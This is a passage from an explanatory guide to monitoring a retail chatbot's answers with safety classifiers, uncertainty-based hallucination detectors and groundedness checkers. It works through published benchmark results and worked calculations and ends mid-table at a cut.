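Both results are valid. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, while some of the rules that Zhao and colleagues used concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which ordinary harm categories don't cover. A classifier with a fixed list of categories can miss violations of these rules because they aren't on its list. Giving gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each answer helped considerably, though it still caught only 44% of the harmful answers. It flagged almost no harmless ones.

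The second test is less independent than the first because Zhao and colleagues entered their own classifier. It had the highest F1 score and caught 49% of the harmful answers. Human reviewers agreed with the test's labels 81.6% of the time, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about the label.

The table's first row shows no false alarms, but with only 300 harmless examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. For the shop, that could mean around 1,000 false alarms a day. Harder examples produce more false alarms. *Exstill* (2026), a paper from the vendor of a competing classifier, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two smaller Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of one set of harmless texts.

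A safety classifier's accuracy in English is a poor guide to its accuracy in other languages. When the Qwen team tested how well classifiers judge answers, Llama Guard 4's F1 score fell from 66.4 in English to 46.8 in Arabic, and WildGuard's, another open guard model, from 74.5 to 44.4. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard lost only about one point, though its developers ran the test. *Bielik Guard* reports that multilingual classifiers wrongly flagged about one in six Polish prompts. In that test, reviewers checked only texts that at least one classifier had flagged, so it couldn't measure how much harmful text all the classifiers missed.

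### When people disagree about harm

A customer asks the shop's assistant how to sharpen a hunting knife. The shop might want a full answer, whereas a company that runs a homework assistant for children might not. Two careful labellers could label the same answer differently because they have different policies in mind.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is meant for texts that are unsafe under some policies but not others. The team trained stricter and looser versions of its classifier and applied the label to texts on which they disagreed. An operator can then treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Which mode scores better depends on the test set. On Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 score was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On the more permissive ToxicChat, it was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in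 loose mode. An operator who chooses a classifier by its score on either set is accepting that set's policy, perhaps without having read it.

Some labels are wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another classifier, reviewed 1,420 apparent failures on English tests. The label was wrong in only 3% of cases where a classifier had flagged a text labelled safe, but much more often where a classifier had not flagged a text labelled harmful.

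### Medical and legal questions

Many harmless answers have to mention harm. The assistant might warn a customer, "Never put the base in water, because the shock could kill you." A lawyer's assistant can't explain fraud without describing it, and a clinic's assistant has to discuss overdoses.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested this on questions rather than answers. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model and the smallest ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. However, in *TRACE* (2026), a test on models that write out their reasoning, the ShieldGemma models often misclassified safe content, though they had high recall.

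Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also make a classifier miss much more harm. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested classifiers on specialised subjects at fixed false alarm rates. A larger ShieldGemma model caught an average of 58.5% of harmful answers when 5% of harmless ones were flagged, and 36.3% when 1% were flagged.

Personal subjects can cause the same problem. *Safety-Flag* includes a sentence by someone who found coming out to their parents hard but freeing. Two of the general language models in the test flagged it, although it contains nothing harmful.

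### Harmless but false answers

Waibl and colleagues did not check the facts in the harmful answers they wrote. An answer that encourages an overdose is harmful even if it gives the wrong dose, and they say that judging factual accuracy is not the task of these systems.

A classifier may recognise some false claims from its training, but not reliably. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested the largest ShieldGemma model on prompts involving misinformation in eight languages. The model marked 6% of the English prompts as unsafe and none of those in Igbo, a language spoken in Nigeria. Llama Guard 3 did significantly better. Qwen3Guard has a category for deliberate falsehoods about governments and public figures, but its prompt includes no record to check claims against.

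The promise of 90 days to return a kettle fits none of Qwen3Guard's eight categories, so a classifier that applied them perfectly would still pass it.

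## Can a model's own uncertainty reveal its errors?

When the assistant promised 90 days, the model may have given "30" almost the same probability as "90". Uncertainty monitors look for such near-ties, either by checking the model's probabilities or by comparing several of its answers to the same question.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because Messi appears often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so the one the model writes is probably wrong.

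### Log-probability and entropy

Suppose the assistant has written "You can return it within" and the next token can only be "30", with a probability of 0.9, or "90", with a probability of 0.1. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability. Using natural logarithms, that is −0.105 for "30" and −2.303 for "90". Monitors usually drop the minus sign, so that a higher score means a less probable token.

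Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options. To calculate it, multiply each probability by its logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign:

entropy = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325

The entropy would be 0.693, the maximum for two options, if both had a probability of 0.5, and 0 if one were certain. Here it is 0.325 whichever number the model writes, whereas the log-probability shows whether the model wrote the likely number or the unlikely one.

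Averaging over all the tokens in an answer can hide the one that matters. Suppose "90" has a probability of 0.1 in a ten-token answer and the other nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99. The average score (negative log probability) is then only 0.24. Perplexity, a common measure, is e raised to the power of that average, which gives 1.27. With "30" in place of "90" it would be 1.02. Manakul and colleagues therefore also recorded the score of the least probable token, which is 2.30 here. But a correct answer can also produce a high score, either because it contains an unusual word or because probability is split between phrasings that mean the same thing, such as "You have 30 days" and "The limit is 30 days".

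### Comparing several answers

SelfCheckGPT, the method that Manakul and colleagues proposed, needs no probabilities. It sends the same question to the model several more times, at a higher temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens more common. It then checks each sentence of the original answer against these samples. Suppose the shop asks five more times how long a customer has to return a kettle:

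1. "You have 30 days to return it."
2. "The return window is 30 days."
3. "You can send it back within 30 days."
4. "You have 60 days to return it."
5. "You have 90 days to return it."

In the most accurate of the method's five versions, a language model judges whether each sample supports the original sentence. The sentence's score is the average of these verdicts, with support counted as 0, no support as 1 and an unclear verdict as 0.5. If the customer received "90 days", which only one sample supports, the score is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for "30 days".

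The other four versions use less computation or compare the texts less directly. One looks for the most similar sentence in each sample, one counts how often the words recur, and one turns the original answer into multiple-choice questions and checks whether the samples lead to the same choices. The last uses a small classifier trained to recognise when one text implies or contradicts another. It performed almost as well as the best version, and Manakul and colleagues suggest it may be the most practical.

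Their test is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences. The best version of the method scored 93.4 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while scoring each sentence by its least probable token got 87.5. Random scoring would have got 73.0, matching the percentage of sentences with errors. At the shop, where 1% of answers are wrong, random scoring would get about 1.

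In the same test, Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with a reference, the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, and the best version's correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured the entropy of meanings instead of words. Their method samples several answers to a question, ten in the main tests, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model checks given the question. The simplest version uses each group's share of the samples as its probability.

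The shop's five samples form three groups: three answers of 30 days, one of 60 and one of 90. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

semantic entropy = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.95

The maximum entropy for five samples is ln 5, or 1.61. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detectors, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.59 here. If the shop had counted exact wordings instead, the entropy would have been 1.61 because all five samples are worded differently, even though three of them agree in meaning.

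Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, whichever answer the customer received. Here the score is 0.95 for both the correct "30 days" and the incorrect "90 days", so a threshold that flags the wrong answer also flags the right one. SelfCheckGPT gave the correct answer a better score, but only because most of the five samples were correct. If three of them had been "90 days", the wrong answer would have scored better.

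The grouping can also be too strict. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The method put these compatible answers in different groups and predicted an error. Long answers need extra steps because two good paragraphs may cover different facts. The method splits a long answer into separate claims, generates questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions.

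Farquhar and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy. However, they withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions, because models that had them made too few errors to study. Unlike those models, the shop's assistant normally has a help page in its prompt.

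### Later tests

Many tests of these methods counted an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this rule with human judgments and found it unreliable, partly because an answer's length affects the overlap. It then repeated the tests using a language model to judge correctness, which agreed more closely with people. On one set of questions, perplexity's AUROC for a Mistral model fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy held up better, averaging 0.760 for a Llama model and 0.712 for the Mistral one. But simple measures of answer length did about as well as semantic entropy or better, even though semantic entropy needs ten extra answers.

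Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same five samples for every method that needed them. These are the ranges of AUROC across the four main models:

| Method | Question answering | Answers based on retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT with the small classifier | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 |

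Perplexity, which needs only the original answer, beat semantic entropy on all four models in both columns. *The Illusion of Progress* found the opposite order, although both tests included the same Llama model. Different question sets and fewer samples may explain part of the disagreement. *BEACON* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, also reports a low figure for semantic entropy, 0.595.

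Even the better scores are of limited use to a company whose assistant is usually right. If the shop's monitor had an AUROC of 0.7, a wrong answer would, on average, rank below 30% of the good ones. Staff reading from the highest score down would see about 29,700 good answers before reaching a wrong answer of average rank.

### Confident errors

All these methods miss errors that the model makes consistently. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of a model that was asked, "What is a third divided by a half?" The model treated "a third" as 3 and answered 6, when the correct answer is two-thirds. The samples repeated the mistake, so the semantic entropy was 0.

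Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not suited to such errors. They designed it to detect "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word differently, for errors that recur however the question is phrased.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy even when the model had the correct knowledge. An early mistake can also make later ones more probable. Once the assistant has written "90 days", a false return date in March follows naturally. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in four small Qwen models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run, and these later claims were nearly four times as common as first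 ones. A monitor might therefore catch the first false claim in a run and miss the rest.

A help page in the prompt can make an error more consistent. If the page gives the outdated limit of 60 days, all five samples will probably repeat it and the semantic entropy will be 0. An uncertainty monitor is more likely to catch an error when the search finds no page, or finds two that conflict, because the samples then tend to differ more.

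Samples can disagree without any of them being wrong. If a customer asks which kettle would make a nice present, five samples might recommend five different kettles. Semantic entropy would then be at its maximum, even though every recommendation was sensible.

### The price of extra samples

Five samples for each of the shop's 100,000 daily answers would mean 500,000 extra answers a day, plus the work of comparing them. Manakul and colleagues warned that their best version might need too much computation to be practical. Fewer samples would reduce the load, and when they cut the number from 20 to 4, that version's correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

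Log-probabilities need no extra samples, but OpenAI did not make GPT-4's available until after Farquhar and colleagues had run their tests. Another model's probabilities are a poor substitute. When Manakul and colleagues used a LLaMA model to score GPT-3's sentences, its average log-probability scored 75.4, compared with 73.0 for random scoring. A company that runs its own model can also use detectors that read the network's internal numbers. In Li and colleagues' tests, some of these did better than perplexity and others did worse.

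Whichever score the shop uses, it needs some answers already marked correct or incorrect to choose a threshold. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) warns that a threshold chosen on one set of questions may perform differently on another.

### Estimating quality by subject

*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) uses log-probabilities to estimate how well a model performs on a whole group of answers, such as all those about returns. This is easier than identifying which answers are wrong.

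At each token, the program calculates entropy from the 20 most probable options. It then summarises the answer in 17 numbers:

- the average, maximum and standard deviation of the entropy
- five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th
- two measures of the distribution's shape, skewness and kurtosis
- the total entropy
- six scores based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, including perplexity

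A small classifier, trained on labelled answers, turns these numbers into a predicted quality between 0 and 1. The monitor averages the predictions for each subject. If returns averaged 0.92 and warranties 0.81, the shop's staff would look at warranties first. Individual predictions can be poor, as long as the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro first tested nine models on ten sets of mathematics and science questions with known answers. In one version, they trained the classifier on an easy set and a very hard one, using only the ten features that describe the entropy's distribution, and estimated each model's accuracy on the other eight sets. For a test closer to live use, they took 1,300 turns from real users' conversations in 11 categories and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini score the answers from 1 to 10. They trained on ten categories, predicted the score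 of the eleventh, and repeated this for every category.

| Model | Average error, science and mathematics | Correlation, science and mathematics | Correlation, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 3 points | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 points | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 points | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 points | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 points | 0.83 | 0.54 |
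| Qwen3 8B | 13 points | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 points | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 points | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 points | 0.98 | −0.22 |

The conversation test failed for the last five models, whose results are compatible with no correlation. Ministral 3 3B shows how little the first test predicts the second. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could not explain why the method works for some models and not for others. The correlations are imprecise even for the models where it worked, because each rests on 11 categories. For Phi-3.5-Mini, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.98. Answer length does not explain Phi-3.5-Mini's result, because length alone had a correlation of only 0.13.

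The choice of training questions matters more than the choice of classifier. Using four training sets instead of one reduced the typical error on science and mathematics from 20–27 percentage points to 6–16, depending on the model. A simpler method that applies a threshold to one feature was often more accurate, but it needs right-or-wrong labels and cannot learn from scores of 1 to 10.

To use Entropy Sentinel, the shop would have to collect scores for a sample of its own answers, confirm that the method works for its model, and retrain the classifier whenever it changed the model's settings. Someone who knows the current policy would need to do the scoring. Without that policy, GPT-5.4-Mini might give a fluent promise of 60 days a high score, and the classifier would learn to do the same.

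## How is an answer checked against a source document?

A groundedness checker compares the answer with the help page the assistant used. This lets it catch errors that an uncertainty monitor misses because the model makes them consistently. Some checkers give the whole answer one score, while others test each claim separately and report which ones fail.

### Four steps on one answer

Suppose a customer asks about returning her kettle, and the shop's search finds a page with four sentences:

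1. "Customers can return small appliances within 30 days of purchase."
2. "The item must be in its original box."
3. "Small appliances include kettles, toasters and irons."
4. "Refunds go to the original payment card."

The assistant replies, "You can return your kettle within 30 days of purchase, and return postage is free." The page supports the 30-day return period, but the model invented the free postage. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that would test this answer in four steps.

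First, a language model splits the answer into claims, here "A customer can return a kettle within 30 days of purchase" and "Return postage is free." The model sees only the answer, so the page can't influence how it words the claims. It has to keep numbers, negations and words such as "may", because "you may get a refund" and "you will get a refund" mean different things. Each claim must also make sense alone. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected examples from 14 tests of such checkers and discarded about 42% of them because a language model judged the statement ambiguous or impossible to verify by itself. One discarded statement was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't show what "this" refers to.

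Second, the checker looks for relevant passages by dividing the page into overlapping groups of sentences. Groups of two would be sentences 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4.

Third, a language model decides whether each group supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. If the groups disagree, a contradiction outranks support, and support outranks no mention. The model then reads the whole page and decides again, using the earlier result only as a hint about where to look.

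| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Whole page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle returnable within 30 days | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Supported |
| Return postage is free | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The checker can confirm the first claim only on the second reading, because sentence 1 gives the limit for small appliances, sentence 3 lists kettles among them, and no group contains both sentences. It finds no support for the postage claim on either reading. If the page had included "Customers pay for return postage", the checker would have labelled that claim contradicted.

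Fourth, the checker combines the labels. One unsupported claim is enough to flag the whole answer, so the checker flags this answer and points to the postage claim. Staff can see what went wrong without rereading the page.

Longer answers bring more false alarms, as they do with a streaming safety classifier. If the checker wrongly rejected 2% of supported claims, and these errors were independent, a correct answer with two claims would have a 4% chance of a false alarm and one with ten claims would have an 18% chance.

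### Is it worth splitting an answer?

Yu and colleagues tested their checker on part of RAGTruth, the most widely used collection of this kind. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), RAGTruth contains 17,790 answers that six language models gave to 2,965 prompts. People marked every word or phrase that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts an answer as bad if it contains at least one marked passage. By that rule, 29.6% of the question-answering responses are bad.

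Yu and colleagues' checker had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 71.8% on 408 of these answers with revised labels. Its F1 score was 0.776, compared with 0.424 for the best competing method. Most of the gain came from checking separate claims against small groups of sentences.

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checker of the same name, found no consistent benefit from splitting. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, only from 75.3% to 75.6%. It lowered the small checker's from 74.7% to 73.3%, and it multiplied the cost by two to four.

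The two results are compatible because the second test started with single sentences, which typically contained two to four facts, while Yu and colleagues started with whole answers. The shop could probably check its short replies one sentence at a time, without splitting the sentences further. Splitting long texts into facts requires many comparisons. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contained 26 to 41 facts each, so checking every fact against five documents took 130 to 205 comparisons per biography.

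### Embedding similarity

The cheapest way to compare an answer with a page is to measure how similar they are. An embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred or more numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in list a. If the page's embedding were (3, 4) and the answer's were (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

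The wrong answer "You can return it within 90 days" has the same subject as the page and nearly the same words as the correct answer, so the wrong number may barely change the embedding. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) examines how well modern embedding models represent numbers in sentences, and notes that these models are also central to retrieval-augmented generation.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how badly such scores can fail. He averaged embedding similarity, word-by-word similarity and the output of an entailment model (explained below), then set the threshold to catch 95% of the wrong answers in each of four test sets.

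| Test set | Where the wrong answers came from | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped in answers to other questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 made errors in biographies | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six models made errors in ordinary tasks | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote wrong answers | 100% |

Embeddings alone also had a false alarm rate of 100% on HaluEval, even with a large OpenAI embedding model. Flagging 95% of answers at random would have caught as many errors with slightly fewer false alarms.

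Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether each HaluEval answer was faithful to its document. It wrongly flagged 7% of the good answers but caught only 67% of the bad ones, so comparing its 7% with the 100% for Sinha's own score exaggerates the gap. That score would still have flagged about 78% of the good answers with its threshold lowered to catch 67% of the bad ones. The 7% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 13.7%, and the paper's appendix gives the figure as 11%.

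The result for Natural Questions suggests that embeddings have a limited use. They could catch an answer about warranties when the customer asked about returns and the search found the returns page, but they are a poor tool for checking whether an answer gives the right number of days for a return.

### Entailment models

An entailment model reads two texts together and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SelfCheckGPT's small classifier, which compares several answers with one another, is an entailment model. A groundedness checker gives an entailment model the page as the first text and the claim as the second. The model can compare "30" with "90" directly, whereas an embedding model processes each text separately.

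In Sinha's test this did not help much. A single entailment model had a false alarm rate of 100% on HaluEval, and a combination of two had 57%, with similar recall.

*MiniCheck* explains that developers trained older entailment models on examples simpler than the claims language models make. A sentence from a language model may contain several facts, and the evidence for one fact may be spread over several sentences of the source. In one example, an interviewer mentions that airlines blame the weather and labour problems for disruption. An expert accepts the weather excuse but not the labour one. A model summarised this as airlines arguing that both are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". Most of the summary is right, but the expert disagreed only about labour. To find the error, a checker has to separate the two excuses and combine both speakers' remarks.

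### MiniCheck's artificial training examples

*MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to create training examples because few real examples of such errors were available. Suppose the claim is "Kettles have a two-year guarantee." GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "All kitchen electricals have a two-year guarantee" and "The shop sells kettles as kitchen electricals." It then writes a document that includes both sentences, and the claim paired with this document is a supported example.

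Next, GPT-4 rewrites the document without one of the two sentences. If the new document no longer supports the claim, the two become an unsupported example. The original and new documents share most of their words, so a checker can't learn to tell them apart by overall similarity and has to look for the missing fact.

A second method starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, and the program removes the source sentences one at a time, checking each time which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing entailment collection. They then trained a model with 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model.

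They tested the small model on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten existing datasets with human labels. Its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test examples cost $0.24 in computing time with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. The claim of GPT-4-level accuracy at 1/400 of the cost was based on these results.

The claim dates from 2024, and both the models and their prices have changed since. Matching GPT-4 also doesn't make a checker reliable. On the dataset built from experts' questions, both models scored only about 59%, when random guessing would score 50%. The finding about training data is more lasting. An older checker trained on 4.7 million examples scored lower, at 70.4%, so carefully constructed examples helped more than a much larger number of ordinary ones.

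Seo and colleagues later tested a larger MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, which did noticeably worse than the best general models on claims that required several steps of reasoning. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 general models they tested, and OpenAI's o1 did best of all. Training a small checker on more multi-step examples also helped, so part of its weakness came from its training rather than its size.

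### Reading another model's hidden states

Some detectors read the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, which are the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token. The shop can't use these detectors if its supplier keeps the model's internals private. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) avoids this problem by having a second model read the finished answer.

This observing model reads the page, the question and the answer, but writes nothing. The program takes the hidden states of the answer's tokens from a layer near the middle and averages them into one list, h. A simple formula, the probe, turns that list into the probability that the answer contains something unsupported:

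probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on 15,090 RAGTruth answers with human labels. Because h contains thousands of numbers, the probe could almost memorise those answers, so the researchers compressed h to 512 numbers during training. This raised the probe's AUROC on new answers.

The researchers tested the probes on 2,700 other RAGTruth answers, 34.9% of which were bad. Two of the researchers had earlier built LettuceDetect, which marks the unsupported words in an answer and was also trained on RAGTruth.

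| Method | AUROC | F1 score | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms, on an older graphics card |
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked for a verdict | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms, on a different machine |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| Average of the 14B probe and LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 ms |

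The probe on the smaller Qwen model took 60 milliseconds to check each answer on an A100, a processor common in data centres. At that speed, one A100 could check the shop's 100,000 daily answers in about 100 minutes.

Asking the same small model for a verdict worked much worse than reading its hidden states with a probe. The comparison favours the probe, which had learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the researchers gave the model a single prompt and did not tune it. MiniCheck was at a similar disadvantage, because it had not been trained on RAGTruth and was designed to check one sentence at a time.

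A second study, *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless supports the general idea. It trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, combined with measurements of attention, meaning how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The probes beat prompting the same model for a verdict in all 12 combinations of three datasets and four model sizes. Their advantage over the best prompted model was smaller. On TRIVIA+, a dataset described below, the best probe had an F1 score of 0.674, against 0.655 for a newer Qwen model prompted for verdicts.

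Performance at the shop will probably be worse than the table suggests. The 14B probe's F1 score fell to about 0.40 on the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answers, of which only about 10% were bad, and at the shop only 1% are bad. RAGTruth's six models also all date from 2023. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* warns that incidental features of the dataset may correlate with its labels. Answer length is one such feature, with an AUROC of 0.664 on its own. But when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the 14B probe still reached 0.881, so it was not simply detecting long answers.

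The probes' performance fell further on other material, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.80 on conversations from HaluEval. Labels that match the intended use matter more than the number of examples. Most of the probes did worse when the researchers trained them on 428,619 question-and-answer pairs, labelled by word overlap and without source pages, than on the 15,090 RAGTruth answers. A shop that wanted a probe would do best to label its own answers against its own help pages.

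### Artificial and natural errors

Developers often create errors for testing, because finding natural ones takes a lot of reading. For HaluEval, researchers instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to write incorrect answers. Sinha calls these errors "real" because a language model wrote them, but errors written on instruction may contain patterns that unintended errors don't.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built the TRIVIA+ dataset to test detectors on natural errors. They gave three models questions and source texts from five existing collections and did not alter the answers. To find enough errors, they chose questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the known correct answer. About 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are bad, compared with 50% in HaluEval.

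Their F1 scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.996 on HaluEval and from 0.61 to 0.69 on TRIVIA+. Part of this fall comes from the lower base rate, which reduces precision and therefore F1. False alarm rates, calculated here from the precision, recall and base rates that they report, allow a fairer comparison:

| Detector | Recall, HaluEval | False alarm rate, HaluEval | Recall, TRIVIA+ | False alarm rate, TRIVIA+ |
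|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked for a verdict | 87% | 24% | 82% | 29% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 12% | 73% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on each dataset | 99% | 0.1% | 77% | 30% |

The trained Mistral model was almost perfect at detecting artificial errors but ordinary at detecting natural ones, probably because it had learned how GPT-3.5 Turbo writes when told to give wrong answers. The model that just gave a verdict did only slightly worse on TRIVIA+, so artificial errors inflate the scores of trained detectors most.

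Volodichev and colleagues found similar traces in another dataset, HaluBench. A simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.84 when given only the answers. It could not have been checking whether the sources supported them, so the researchers filtered the dataset before using it.

In Sinha's test on HaluEval, GPT-4o-mini had fewer false alarms and lower recall than Claude had on the same dataset. A different model or prompt can change both rates considerably.

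Both methods scored lower on long sources. The verdicts' F1 score fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, and the trained model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. A single help page may be short enough to avoid the problem, but five pages returned by a search may be too long.

If the shop's monitor had the same error rates as Claude on TRIVIA+, it would catch about 820 of the 1,000 wrong answers each day and wrongly flag about 28,700 good ones. The shop's questions are probably easier, because Chen and colleagues chose difficult questions for TRIVIA+. Still, the false alarm rate would have to be much lower before staff could read every flagged answer.

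### Errors in the labels

All these scores depend on the human labels being right, but people make mistakes, especially when they have to search a long document for something that isn't there. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds, but individual annotators were still right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels per sentence and used the majority label.

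RAGTruth's original labels missed many errors. Yu and colleagues report that when two annotators independently reviewed 408 of its answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Finding the unmarked errors would have lowered a detector's score. Yu and colleagues then relabelled 2,675 answers and reported 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels. However, two of the paper's authors did the relabelling, and they may have applied the same criteria for errors as their checker.

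Label errors can change which detector looks best. Seo and colleagues found that, of 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, a football report called a team "United" and the statement being checked called it the "Red Devils". A reader who knows that both names refer to Manchester United would consider the statement supported, but another reader might not. Other cases involved rounding, such as 1,000 for 1,000.3.

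After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck's score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but its rank among nine models fell from second to fifth. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. The way the researchers searched for mistakes may explain some of this change. They inspected an example only if at least one of four large language models disagreed with its label and three automatic checks approved that model's reasoning. This method misses errors that the models share with the annotators, so it may favour other large models over a small checker, even though the researchers left the four models out of the ranking. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) used a similar method on AggreFact, which later became part of LLM-AggreFact, and concluded from cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the label that at least 6% of the labels were wrong.

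Using a language model to supply the labels is cheaper but can be badly misleading. Chen and colleagues labelled their test answers with a model's verdicts, then scored the same detector with three examples added to its prompt. Its F1 score was 0.929 against the model's labels and 0.692 against the human ones. The high score mostly measured how often the model agreed with itself. The shop could make the same mistake if it used one model both to check its answers and to label its test set.

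### When the source is wrong

Chen and colleagues assume that the source text is accurate, and better labels would not help when it isn't. If 300 of the shop's 1,000 wrong answers each day repeated an error from a help page, even a perfect groundedness checker would miss those 300, so its recall could not exceed 70%.

The page may also be accurate but wrong for this customer. If the search finds the policy for business accounts, which allows 60 days, the assistant can repeat it faithfully to someone who has only 30. An answer can mislead by omission too. The page at the start of this section fully supports "You can return your kettle within 30 days", but that answer leaves out the condition about the original box. A checker that tests only the claims in the answer won't detect the omission.

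The checker would flag a claim that return postage is free if the page didn't mention it, even if the claim were true. Yu and colleagues defend this strictness for policies and product details, because information from a model's training may apply to a different plan or an earlier date.

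## How is an answer checked against known facts?

The shop can catch an answer that repeats an outdated help page only if it checks the answer against a reference that doesn't come from that page. If the assistant writes, "You bought the kettle on 3 March, so you can return it until 2 April," a monitor can look up the purchase date in the order database, add 30 days and compare the result with the deadline in the answer.

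### Where the known facts come from

A company has six main sources of ground truth for a live assistant:

| Source | Example at the shop | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
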